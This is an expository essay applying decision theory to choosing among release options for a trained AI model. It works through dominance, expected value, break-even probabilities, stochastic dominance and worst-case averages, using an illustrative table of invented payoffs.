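# Decision rules for releasing an AI model when the options have no single ranking

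## The release decision and why its options may have no single ranking

After training an AI model, a developer must decide whether to keep it in-house, give access to a small group of vetted users, offer it to the public with safeguards, or publish its weights, the numbers produced by training, which let anyone with suitable hardware run and alter the model. A release option is one way of releasing or withholding the model, including the channel through which people reach it and the safeguards around it. Wider access usually does more good because more people can put the model to more uses, but it also gives more help to anyone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

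Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain, has a standard method for problems like this one. The developer assigns a value and a probability to each possible result, then chooses the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its results weighted by their probabilities. This method always produces a ranking, but it requires a single set of values, a single set of probabilities and a willingness to go by averages even when one rare result is terrible. People in the same company may disagree about any of these after reading the same test results, and even one person may be unable to settle them. Some release options may then have no order, and the developer needs either a rule that works without one or a reason to impose one.

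### The parts of the decision

*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) reviews the research on choice without a full ranking, starting from the usual formal description of a choice under uncertainty. The decision-maker, here the developer, does not know which of a set of possible states of the world is the actual one. Each option assigns an outcome to each state, so x(s) is the outcome if the developer takes option x and the state is s. A probability p(s) measures how likely the state is, and a value u(x(s)) measures how good the outcome is.

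Suppose a capable criminal group wants a model's help in breaking into hospital networks. This is a state, and the outcome it leads to depends on the release decision. If the model is public, several hospitals may close, but if the model is never released, the same state leads to no closures. A decision-maker therefore assigns probabilities to states and values to outcomes.

This division of labour works only if the developer's choice does not change the probabilities of the states. Publishing the weights might tempt people who would otherwise never have tried anything, and then the probability that someone tries would differ between options. The developer can avoid this problem by defining the states by what people would attempt if they had the chance, which does not depend on whether the developer gives them that chance.

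A developer that also publishes weights has more than a yes-or-no choice about release, because a finished model may be fit for its website but not for download. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, put a risk-management policy on its website on 3 December 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Under the policy, the company assesses downloadable models separately from the services on its website and its API, the interface through which other software calls a model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) explained that DeepSeek does this because a developer has less control over how people use a model once its weights are out, and the guardrails on its own servers do not apply to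 downloaded copies. DeepSeek therefore tests every candidate for open weights without those guardrails.

### A running example

In this example, a developer has five release options. The numbers are invented to make the comparisons easy to follow and are not estimates for any real model.

- **Withhold**: nobody outside the company uses the model.
- **Trusted access**: vetted users get it.
- **General release**: anyone can use it through the developer's own service, behind a new filter that refuses dangerous requests.
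- **Old filter**: the same public service, behind the developer's previous filter, which refuses more harmless requests and stops fewer attacks.
- **Open weights**: anyone can download the model.

There are three states: nobody would make a serious attempt to misuse the model (probability 0.90), someone would make a weak attempt (0.09), or someone would make a strong one (0.01).

| Release option | No serious misuse attempt (0.90) | Weak attempt (0.09) | Strong attempt (0.01) |
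|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trusted access | 4 | 4 | -20 |
| General release | 10 | 8 | -300 |
| Old filter | 9 | 6 | -350 |
| Open weights | 12 | -100 | -400 |

The units are arbitrary. Withhold is the zero point, so a score of 10 means the release does ten units more good than withholding the model, and -300 means it does 300 units more harm. If nobody attempts serious misuse, Open weights scores highest. A weak attempt barely lowers the score of General release, because the new filter handles it, but does great harm under Open weights, where an attacker has no filter to get past. A strong attempt gets past the filters too, but Trusted access then loses much less because few people have accounts.

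Old filter has a lower value than General release in every state (9 against 10, 6 against 8, and -350 against -300), so General release has state-by-state dominance over it. One option dominates another in this sense if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. This ranking does not depend on how likely each state is. Someone who thinks a strong attempt has ten times the probability in the table will still prefer General release to Old filter, and so will someone who thinks a strong attempt is impossible. The exact values do not matter either, as long as the order of the two options within each state stays the same.

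The first and last columns show that no other option loses in this way. With no serious attempt, the order from best to worst is Open weights, General release, Old filter, Trusted access, Withhold. With a strong attempt, it is Withhold, Trusted access, General release, Old filter, Open weights. General release ranks above Old filter in both columns, but the other nine pairs of options change order, so neither option in those pairs is better in every state.

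State-by-state dominance removes one option, the old filter, which a developer could reject without decision theory. It leaves four options, and choosing among them is hard because a gain in the likely state comes with a loss in an unlikely one.

### Complete rankings and partial orders

All the terms for such cases are defined by one relation, "at least as good as". Option A is better than option B if A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A. The two are equally good if each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable if neither is.

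A complete ranking orders every pair of options, while a partial order leaves some pairs unranked. Both are normally transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. State-by-state dominance gives a partial order of the five release options, with only one pair ranked. Incomparability in this sense depends on the rule in use, since expected value ranks all five options from the same table.

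An undominated option is one that no other available option beats under the rule in use. With a complete ranking, it is the best option or tied for best, but with a partial order, which can leave some pairs unranked, it may be neither. Cailloux and Destercke give the case of someone who learns only that nothing beats option *a* among three options. If the options have a complete ranking without ties, *a* must be better than the other two, but if some pairs really have no ranking, it follows only that neither of the others is better than *a*. In the release example, Withhold and Open weights are both undominated, but that is not enough to recommend either.

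Whether an option is dominated also depends on which other options are available. If the new filter is not ready and General release drops off the list, no remaining option dominates Old filter, even though Old filter's values have not changed. It does better than Withhold and Trusted access when nobody attempts serious misuse, and better than Open weights when somebody does. A developer can therefore make a poor option look reasonable by leaving a good one off its list.

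Classical decision theory assumes that the ranking is complete. The first axiom of Leonard Savage's foundational theory is that a person can compare any two acts. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern also included completeness in their axioms for expected utility, but Cailloux and Destercke point out that they thought it "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate idealization.

The developer has to take one of the options, but this does not justify the assumption that it has a single ranking with that option at the top, because people's choices often do not reflect a stable ranking. Cailloux and Destercke recount an experiment by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic that used two procedures to find out which of two programmes for a polluted beach people preferred. Both procedures should produce the same ranking if people have one. One programme would clean the beach completely for $750,000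 a year, and the other would clean it partially for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly between the two, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people saw one programme in full and the other with a figure missing, and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 12% preferred the complete clean-up.

A company board could easily behave like this. Its members might favour caution when asked which option to take, but favour release when asked how much public benefit would make up for a given risk. However, the experiment involved hypothetical choices by members of the public. It is evidence of how people compare options, and it doesn't settle whether a developer that thought long enough could, or should, arrive at a complete ranking. Cailloux and Destercke separate the descriptive question from the normative one, and note that people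 sometimes revise their preferences after further thought.

### Incomparable is different from equally good

Suppose the board cannot rank Trusted access against General release. It can use the small-improvement test to check whether the two are equally good, in which case a coin toss would do. If they are equally good, a slightly better version of Trusted access must be better than General release.

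If the developer sped up its vetting a little, Trusted access might be worth 4.1 instead of 4 in the first two states and still -20 in the third. This improved version dominates the original because it is better in two states and no worse in the other. If the original were as good as General release, the improved version would therefore be better than General release, and the board's difficulty would be resolved. But the board would almost certainly still be stuck, because its members could not decide whether a wider public benefit is worth a small chance of losing 300, and an extra 0.1 does not help them decide. So the board did not consider the original Trusted access and General release equally good.

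The test rules out only equality. One release option may still be better than the other, even if the board cannot tell which. For example, adding a dollar to one of two sealed boxes of cash does not reveal which to take, though one may well hold more money than the other. The test also depends on transitivity and on the board being able to recognise a small improvement.

A board that treats incomparable options as equal can end up with a worse option than it started with. It might swap the improved Trusted access for General release because neither is better, and later swap General release for the original Trusted access for the same reason. The original is worse than the improved version in two states and better in none.

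### Where the gaps come from

One reason the options may have no single ranking is an unsettled attitude to risk. Two board members may accept every number in the table and still rank Trusted access and General release differently, because only one of them would accept a 1-in-100 chance of losing 300 units in exchange for six extra units in the most likely state.

Unsettled values can also leave the options without a single ranking. Each number in the table adds up benefits and harms that fall on different people, and someone who gives more weight to the victims of an attack would replace the -300 with a much lower number. Cailloux and Destercke describe one approach, which keeps a set of value assignments and counts one option as better than another only if it is better under every assignment.

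The third source is uncertainty about the probabilities. A new model has no long record of attacks for estimating the chance of a strong attempt, and the evidence may fit 0.01 no better than a figure several times higher or lower. The developer can then work with a set of probabilities, and the ranking of some options may depend on which probability in the set is used.

A gap in a ranking can reflect missing knowledge or a real absence of order, and the difference matters. Cailloux and Destercke allow for both, and one of their examples shows how options can be incomparable even when all their scores are known exactly. In it, each option has a score on three criteria, and A counts as at least as good as B if A scores at least as high on at least two criteria and does not fall short by two points or more on any. If one option scores 0, 0 and 2 and another scores 1, 1 and 0, neither is at least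 as good as the other. The first matches or beats the second on only one criterion, and the second falls two points short on the third.

Whether a developer should keep testing depends partly on why the options can't be ranked. More testing may narrow the range of probabilities for a strong attempt, and that may make it possible to rank them. But testing can't settle how much weight the victims' losses should have against the users' gains.

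It is hard to tell from outside whether a particular developer faces incomparable options. Cailloux and Destercke mention Danan and Ziegelmeyer's proposal to treat two options as incomparable for a person who will pay a small amount to postpone the choice. Developers do delay releases at some cost to themselves, but these delays don't necessarily show that their options are incomparable. Postponing a release means withholding the model in the meantime, which is itself one of the options, and a developer with a complete ranking would also pay to wait if new test results might change its mind.

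## Expected value and the break-even probability

Expected value gives a complete ranking because it reduces each release option to a single number. For General release, this is 0.90 × 10 + 0.09 × 8 + 0.01 × (-300) = 6.72. Old filter gets 5.14, Trusted access 3.76, Withhold 0 and Open weights -2.2, so a developer that follows this rule chooses General release.

This rule depends on the sizes of the values, while state-by-state dominance depends only on their order within each state. If the developer writes that a strong attempt under General release loses thirty times what an uneventful release gains, that ratio has to reflect its actual judgment.

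Open weights comes last only because of the numbers in the example. It would rank above General release if its value with no serious misuse attempt were about 22 instead of 12. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists benefits that a developer could easily leave out of its estimate, such as outside scrutiny of the model, academic safety research and a wider spread of power over AI. It also cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk.

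### Why go by the average?

One argument for maximizing expected value is that, over an endless series of independent gambles, someone who always does so will almost certainly do better than someone who follows a different rule. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, reports a general consensus that this argument fails, partly because nobody faces an endless series. A developer releases only a handful of models, and a bad enough release could prevent any later ones.

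The standard defence therefore starts from axioms about preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory has four in the version that Demski gives on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Completeness and transitivity mean the same as before, but now apply to gambles as well as certain outcomes. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. For example, a board that prefers General release to Trusted access should still prefer it if there is a 50% chance that a regulator will block whichever option the board chooses.

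If someone's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a scale of value on which they always prefer the gamble with the higher expected value. The numbers on the scale come from the points of indifference that continuity guarantees. If the board's values for three outcomes are 10, 4 and -300, it is indifferent between getting the 4 for certain and taking a gamble with about a 1.9% chance of -300 and a 98.1% chance of 10. The value of -300 therefore reflects how much risk of the worst outcome the board would accept for a chance at the best one.

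If the developer fills in the table with estimates of how much good or harm each outcome does, for instance in lives saved and lost, the axioms do not justify averaging those estimates, and doing so needs a separate argument. Tarsney points out that the axioms do not even require someone who cares only about saving lives to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people to a 51% chance of saving 10. They require only that the person maximise the expected value of *some* scale that rises with the number of lives saved, and a very cautious person's scale may rise very little after the first ten.

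Completeness is the axiom most in dispute here. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called it dubious as an idealization and allowed that it might be more realistic to suppose that people sometimes can neither rank two alternatives nor call them equally desirable. They thought it was a question of fact how often this happens to individuals and organisations. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a parallel theory that drops the assumption that every two alternatives are comparable. Whether completeness holds also depends on what a preference is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. If preferring an option just means choosing it, completeness follows automatically, since the developer must do something. It does not follow automatically if preferring means judging the option better, which a board needs to do when it has to explain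 its decision to the public.

The axioms do not supply the probabilities either. Cailloux and Destercke note that von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, while Savage derives them from a person's preferences between acts. The 0.01 in the example is best understood as a degree of belief, because there is no record of attacks from which to calculate a frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes this interpretation as common among expected utility theorists.

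### The break-even probability

A developer that is unsure of a probability can turn the calculation round and ask how high the probability would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a release brings a benefit B if all goes well and a loss C if it does not, while withholding brings 0. If p is the probability of the loss, the expected value of releasing is (1 - p)B - pC. This is above zero, and the developer should release, when

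p < B / (B + C).

With a benefit of 10 and a loss of 300, the break-even probability is 10/310, or about 3.2%. It depends only on the ratio of loss to benefit, so multiplying both by ten leaves it unchanged.

Pauker and Kassirer introduced the same rule to medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* In *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), the rule is that a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease is above H/(B + H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the harm of treating someone who is not. A release instead requires the probability of an attack to be below a threshold, because a release does good when the attack is absent, while treatment does good when the disease is present.

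Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same thing twice. Doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot by finding the clot that treatment was meant to prevent, so clots can be counted in both the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes. A developer would make a similar mistake if it lowered both the probability of a strong attempt and the loss from one because its filter stops some attacks.

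The method also works with more than two outcomes, as in the running example. Let p be the probability of a strong attempt. If the probability of a weak attempt stays at 0.09, the probability of no serious attempt is 0.91 - p.

| Release option | Expected value | If p is 1% | If p is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trusted access | 4 - 24p | 3.76 | 3.28 |
| General release | 9.82 - 310p | 6.72 | 0.52 |
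| Old filter | 8.73 - 359p | 5.14 | -2.04 |
| Open weights | 1.92 - 412p | -2.2 | -10.44 |

General release beats Trusted access only if p is below about 2.0%, and beats Withhold only if p is below about 3.2%. Trusted access beats Withhold until p reaches about 16.7%. If p is 3%, a board that compared only General release and Withhold would choose General release, although the expected value of Trusted access is about six times as high.

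### Telling 1% from 3%

An estimate of 1% therefore leads to a public release, and an estimate of 3% to a release for vetted users only. Evidence that separates the two is very hard to get. Suppose the developer found 30 comparable earlier releases, none of which attracted a strong attempt. The chance of such a record is about 74% if the true probability is 1% per release and about 40% if it is 3%, so the record is less than twice as likely under the lower figure. In practice there may not be 30 comparable releases, and a more capable model may attract attackers who ignored the earlier ones.

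Published attempts to quantify misuse face the same difficulty. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate expected harm as the number of attacks per year, times the probability that an attack succeeds, times the harm a successful attack does. They then multiply the harm that AI adds by a factor for the release condition, which is 1 for a public API, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for open weights. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The attack volumes, success probabilities and release factors are their own illustrative figures. For biological misuse, they found the evidence too thin to support a number.

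A small change in a risk estimate can also reverse the decision when the risk is human extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models a society that can use an AI which raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of extinction. He takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about six times a year's consumption. At a 1% risk, the expected loss of life from another year with the AI is equivalent to 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. At a 2% risk the loss is 12%, so society should stop at once. If utility is logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value, society in the 1% case runs the AI for 40 years and accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones made up both risk figures, and says that our uncertainty surely includes both.

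The best option can stay the same even when the inputs are uncertain. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a game in which a lab can release a new model to everyone or give it to defenders first, leaving attackers one generation behind. For each step from one model to the next, giving defenders early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of 150 random draws of the uncertain inputs. This result holds only under the game's assumptions, but a developer can run the same kind of check. In the running example, Trusted access beats Withhold at both p = 1% and p = 3%, so the board can choose between those two options without agreeing on p. It can also work with the whole range of probabilities instead of choosing one.

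Break-even points also help show whether more testing is worthwhile. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) recommends a diagnostic test only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Similarly, a test that could raise a developer's estimate from 1% to 1.5% at most would not help with this decision, because General release would still rank first.

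### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Suppose a board member suggests a fourth state, with a probability of one in ten million, in which General release leads to a loss of a billion units. This state alone lowers the option's expected value by 100 units, which nothing in the original table can offset. No test could distinguish a probability of one in ten million from one in ten billion, but at the lower figure the state subtracts only 0.1 units and General release still has the highest expected value.

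Philosophers call extreme cases of this kind Pascal's mugging. Tarsney gives the example of Nick Bostrom's estimate that future civilization might support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct, an extremely small reduction in the risk of extinction has a higher expected value than saving a billion people now. Tarsney objects that expected value makes it compulsory to prefer the long shot, though he doesn't think that preference is irrational.

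A defender of expected value can reply by capping how good or bad an outcome can be. In Jones's model, if people are more risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies, even infinite consumption has a finite value, and society accepts much less risk for the sake of growth. But his model holds population constant. Bostrom's figure comes from the number of future people, so capping how good each life can be does not cap the total value.

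One could also reply that tiny probabilities count on both sides. A withheld model might have helped to stop a pandemic, so a developer that counts remote disasters from release should also count those from withholding. This is fair, but it doesn't make the decision easier, because the answer now depends on the difference between two numbers that nobody can estimate. A defender of expected value might accept this and say that our intuitions about very small probabilities are not worth much. Even if that is right and the rule is correct, the developer still cannot apply it.

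### Expected values that are infinite or undefined

Some gambles have no usable expected value. In the St Petersburg game, a player flips a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every tails. A game that lasts one flip longer is half as likely but pays twice as much, so every possible length adds the same amount to the expected value, which is therefore infinite.

Harms can behave like this when their distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that larger harms become less likely only slowly. Suppose General release also carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a loss of 3,000, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a loss of 30,000, and so on indefinitely. Each of these possible losses lowers the expected value by 3. The first puts General release below Trusted access, the first three together put it below Withhold, and the whole series makes its expected value minus infinity. If the possible benefits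 have the same kind of tail, the expected value is undefined because it combines an infinite gain with an infinite loss. Expected value then cannot rank General release against any other option, so it does not provide the complete ranking that was its main attraction.

If losses are capped because a release can't destroy more than there is, the expected value exists, but it depends on where the cap is set. In this example, every tenfold increase in the worst possible loss lowers the expected value by another 3 units. Tarsney proposes giving up expected values and comparing each option's chances of reaching each level of value.

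### Who bears the harm

Expected value adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. The 10 units from General release might consist of small conveniences for millions of users, while most of the 300-unit loss falls on patients in hospitals that attackers have shut down.

A developer can answer this by giving the victims' losses more weight. Djulbegovic and colleagues similarly multiply the harm of a treatment by the importance the patient attaches to it. If the developer doubles the weight of losses from a strong attempt, General release beats Trusted access only when p is below about 1.0%, instead of 2.0%. The board's estimate of 1% is then almost exactly at the break-even point.

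But a patient who sets such a weight also stands to gain from the treatment, whereas a developer sets it for strangers and earns money from the release. Those strangers would also disagree with one another about the weight. Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards, because extra consumption is worth more to them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticizes cost-benefit analysis more broadly as poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it is hard to account for effects on public goods and harms that nobody can quantify.

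Some people would refuse to name any weight because they think it is wrong to expose bystanders to a serious risk for the convenience of others, no matter how many people benefit. A cap on expected harm comes closer to their view, because a larger benefit does not raise the cap.

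## First-order and second-order stochastic dominance

Board members who weigh losses differently get different expected values from the same table, but they may still agree on how to rank some pairs of options. First-order stochastic dominance ranks the pairs on which everyone who prefers more value to less must agree. Second-order dominance requires agreement only among those who are also not risk-seeking, so it ranks more pairs.

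Both orders compare cumulative distribution functions. An option's cumulative distribution function F gives, for every level of value t, the probability that the outcome is t or lower:

F(t) = P(outcome ≤ t).

For General release, F is 0 below -300, then jumps to 0.01 at -300, to 0.10 at 8 and to 1 at 10. A low F is good because it means a small chance of an outcome of t or less.

### First-order dominance

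Let F be the distribution function of option A and G that of option B. A has first-order dominance over B if

F(t) ≤ G(t) for every t, and F(t) < G(t) for at least one t.

A can have first-order dominance over B even if B is better in some states. Suppose a coin toss decides the outcome. A yields 10 on heads and 2 on tails, while B yields 1 on heads and 9 on tails. B is better by 7 on tails, so A does not dominate B state by state. But A gives an even chance of 10 or 2 and B an even chance of 9 or 1, so A has first-order dominance. Someone who accepts this ranking cares only about how likely each value is, not about the state in which it arises. If a board cares who suffers in a particular state, the values in its table have to reflect that already.

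A utility function converts the values in the table into numbers that reflect a person's attitude to risk, and the person prefers the option with the higher average of those numbers, called its expected utility. A has first-order dominance over a different gamble B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's for every utility function that never falls as value rises, so everyone with such a utility function agrees that A is at least as good as B. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, state this theorem and cite several earlier proofs, including those of Hadar and Russell (1969) and Hanoch and Levy (1969).

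To see why agreement requires dominance, take a person who cares only about whether the outcome is above some level t. This person's utility is 1 above t and 0 otherwise, so the expected utility of A is 1 - F(t). If F were higher than G at t, this person would prefer B. Agreement among all such people, one for each t, therefore requires F to be no higher than G anywhere. In the other direction, integration by parts gives

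expected utility of A - expected utility of B = ∫ u′(x) [G(x) - F(x)] dx,

where u′ is the slope of the utility function. The slope is never negative, and under dominance the bracket is never negative either, so A cannot come out worse.

First-order dominance depends only on the order of the values, so a board can change the spacing between them without affecting the result. It can also rank some options that expected value cannot. If General release and Old filter had the same heavy tail of losses, both expected values could be minus infinity, but General release would still dominate.

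In the running example, first-order dominance removes only Old filter, which is dominated by General release. An option can dominate another only if its best and worst outcomes are both at least as good as the other's. Every option has its best outcome when nobody attempts serious misuse and its worst after a strong attempt. General release and Old filter are the only two options ranked the same way in both states, with General release higher.

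State-by-state dominance gave the same result because no option in the example does better when misuse is more serious. The strong attempt is therefore the worst 1% of cases for every option, and comparing distributions amounts to comparing states. First-order dominance could give a different result if the options failed in different states, as the coin gambles do.

First-order dominance does not rule out Open weights, because only Open weights can reach a value above 10. To prefer it to General release, a person who otherwise values every unit equally would have to value each unit between 10 and 12 about six times as much as each unit below 10. First-order dominance requires agreement from everyone who prefers more value to less, including this person.

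### Second-order dominance

A has second-order dominance over B if

Let F and G be the cumulative distribution functions of the outcomes of two release options, with higher values being better. The first option second-order stochastically dominates the second if ∫ [G(t) - F(t)] dt, taken from the lowest possible value up to x, is at least 0 for every x and above 0 for some x.

F may now be higher than G in places, as long as A has built up a large enough advantage at lower values. An advantage at high values cannot make up for a disadvantage at low ones.

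The theorem for second-order dominance is that A dominates B exactly when everyone with an increasing, concave utility function rates A at least as highly as B, again leaving aside identical gambles. Concave means that each further unit of value adds no more utility than the one before, so these people are not risk-seeking.

The proof uses a different test person, whose utility rises one for one with value up to t and then stays flat. This person cares only about how far the outcome falls short of t. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński explain in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models* that the average shortfall equals the area under the distribution function up to t. If the test people for every t agree that F is at least as good as G, the area under F is never larger than the area under G, which is the condition above. Adding up these utility functions with positive weights can approximate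 any increasing concave function, so everyone who is not risk-seeking also agrees.

### What makes one option riskier

When two options have the same expected value and one second-order dominates the other, the dominated option is riskier. *Increasing Risk* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1970) compared four possible meanings of "Y is riskier than X". Y might have the same distribution as X plus noise that averages zero for every value of X. Every risk-averse person might prefer X. Y might have more weight in the tails, which covers any sequence of mean-preserving spreads. Such a spread moves probability from the middle of a distribution to both sides without changing the mean. Finally, Y might have a higher variance. The paper proved that the first three meanings give the same ordering.

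Suppose that after a weak attempt, General release were worth either 3 or 13 with equal probability, instead of 8 for certain. Its expected value would still be 6.72, but no risk-averse board member would welcome the change.

Variance gives a different order because unusually good outcomes increase it, as if they were risk. For example, suppose one gamble has a 1% chance of paying 100 and otherwise pays 0, while another has a 10% chance of losing 8 and otherwise pays 2. Both have a mean of 1. The first has a variance of 99 and the second has a variance of 9, but the first can never lose, and someone who counts losses double would prefer it.

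The original proof contained a mistake in how one lemma constructed the spreads. Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) corrected it in their comment *Increasing risk .1. A definition* and showed that all the conclusions stand. *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk* (Abe, 2024) gives a simpler way to build the sequence of spreads for gambles like those in the running example.

According to *On a Stochastic Model of Diversification* (2022), if one option second-order dominates another and their means differ, the better option can be turned into the worse one by first making it worse in the first-order sense and then spreading it out. For example, subtracting 8.92 from General release in every state lowers its expected value to -2.2, equal to that of Open weights. Open weights is a mean-preserving spread of this reduced version, so a risk-averse board would not prefer Open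 weights even to the reduced version.

*A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (2024) gives another condition, which would suit a developer deciding whether to add a feature. Adding a risk generally makes a position less desirable for risk-averse people if the risk has a negative expected value in adverse scenarios. Suppose a plug-in changed the values of General release from 10, 8 and -300 to 11, 6 and -400. The plug-in would improve the outcome 90% of the time, but General release without it would second-order dominate the version with it.

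### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk is the average outcome in the worst fraction p of cases. The worst 5% of cases under General release consist of the 1% in which it loses 300 and another 4% in which it is worth 8, so the average is (0.01 × (-300) + 0.04 × 8) / 0.05 = -53.6.

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński show that one option is at least as good as another in the second-order sense exactly when its average outcome over the worst fraction p of cases is at least as high for every p. As p approaches zero, this average approaches the worst possible outcome, and at p = 1 it is the expected value. An option therefore cannot dominate another in the second-order sense if its worst outcome or its expected value is lower.

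| Release option | Worst 1% | Worst 5% | Worst 10% | Worst 50% | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trusted access | -20 | -0.8 | 1.6 | 3.52 | 3.76 |
| General release | -300 | -53.6 | -22.8 | 3.44 | 6.72 |
| Old filter | -350 | -65.2 | -29.6 | 1.28 | 5.14 |
| Open weights | -400 | -160 | -130 | -16.4 | -2.2 |

Open weights is lowest in all five columns, but those columns do not cover every fraction. The distribution functions cover all of them, so the next table gives the running total of the gap between the functions for Open weights and General release, starting from -400.

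| Range of values | Open weights | General release | Gap × width | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -400 to -300 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| -300 to -100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.00 |
| -100 to 8 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 9.72 | 10.72 |
| 8 to 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 10.72 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.10 | 1 | -1.80 | 8.92 |

The total never turns negative, so General release second-order dominates Open weights. The total ends at 8.92, the difference between the two expected values. Withhold, Trusted access and Old filter also dominate Open weights by the same calculation. A board member who accepts the table and is not risk-seeking therefore has no reason to publish the weights, however heavily they count losses.

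This result does not depend on precise probabilities. If the chance of a strong attempt stays at 1%, General release dominates Open weights as long as the chance of a weak attempt is above about 0.9%, a tenth of the figure in the example. The result is more sensitive to the benefits. If the benefit of Open weights were above about 22, Open weights would have the higher expected value, and neither option would dominate the other.

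Withhold, Trusted access and General release remain unranked. Their expected values rise in that order (0, 3.76 and 6.72), but their worst outcomes get worse (0, -20 and -300). A board could force a complete ranking by choosing one fraction and comparing only the options' averages over that worst fraction of outcomes. Withhold ranks first for any fraction below 6%, Trusted access between 6% and about 51%, and General release above that. The choice of fraction would then decide the release, and the board could not determine the right fraction from the test results.

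### Almost stochastic dominance

Leshno and Levy think that dominance often fails to rank options because of implausible preferences. They compare a gamble that pays a million dollars with probability 0.99 and otherwise nothing with a certain payment of one dollar. Neither dominates the other, even in the second-order sense, because a person who gets no benefit from money beyond the first dollar would take the certain dollar. They doubt that anyone like this exists, so they propose a rule for "most" decision-makers instead of all.

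Under their rule, A has almost first-order dominance over B if

(area where F is above G) / (total area between F and G) ≤ ε,

where ε is a number below one half that the user chooses. The violating area is the part in which A does worse. In the million-dollar example, it is about one hundred-millionth of the total.

The rule also requires agreement, but among fewer people. It holds exactly when A is at least as good for everyone whose utility function is at most 1/ε - 1 times as steep at its steepest as at its shallowest. The rule approaches first-order dominance as ε approaches zero, and becomes a comparison of expected values as ε approaches one half, because the permitted ratio of slopes then approaches 1.

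For General release over Trusted access, the violation lies between -300 and -20. At any value in that range, General release has a 1% chance of an outcome at or below that value, and Trusted access has none. The area of the violation is 0.01 × 280 = 2.8. General release has the advantage between 4 and 10, with an area of 0.99 × 4 + 0.90 × 2 = 5.76. The violation is 2.8 of the total area of 8.56, or about 33%. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) uses the term minimum violation ratio for this figure, which is the smallest ε at which the rule ranks the pair.

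At 33%, the permitted ratio of slopes is about 2.06, so a board member who counts each unit of loss slightly more than twice as heavily as a unit of gain prefers Trusted access. The violation for Trusted access over Withhold is 4.8%, and losses would have to count 19.8 times as heavily as gains before Withhold became better. An ε of 5% would rank Trusted access above Withhold and leave General release unranked against both.

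Leshno and Levy admit that ε, the largest acceptable violation, is subjective and suggest finding it by experiment. Levy, Leshno and Leibovitch (2010), in *Economically relevant preferences for all observed epsilon*, used the choices of 400 people to define a set of preferences that occur in practice. For some pairs that the usual dominance rules cannot rank, every subject chose the same option, and the amounts of money involved hardly affected the results. This supports ignoring violations that nobody minds, but not the 33% violation in the example. The board is divided over that pair, and the violation matters to anyone who weighs losses a little more than twice as heavily as gains.

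People's choices may also be a poor guide to what they should accept. *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training* describes a 2006 experiment by Birnbaum in which over 70% of participants chose a gamble even though the alternative first-order dominated it. Levy found no significant violations in his own experiments, described in *First degree stochastic dominance violations*. He attributes the violations that do occur to bounded rationality, and observed fewer when the dominance was easier to see. If he is right, experiments with clearly presented gambles could still reveal what people accept. But the subjects would be gambling with their own money, whereas releasing a model puts other people at risk.

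Calling the excluded preferences extreme is also debatable. Leshno and Levy's restriction rules out logarithmic utility when outcomes can come arbitrarily close to zero, because its slope there has no upper limit. Economists often use logarithmic utility, and Jones used it in his model of AI and extinction. Leshno and Levy developed their rule partly to defend the advice that long-term investors should hold more shares. As the number of periods grows, the violation of dominance for shares over bonds shrinks towards zero, but a developer that makes a few large releases cannot rely on the same effect.

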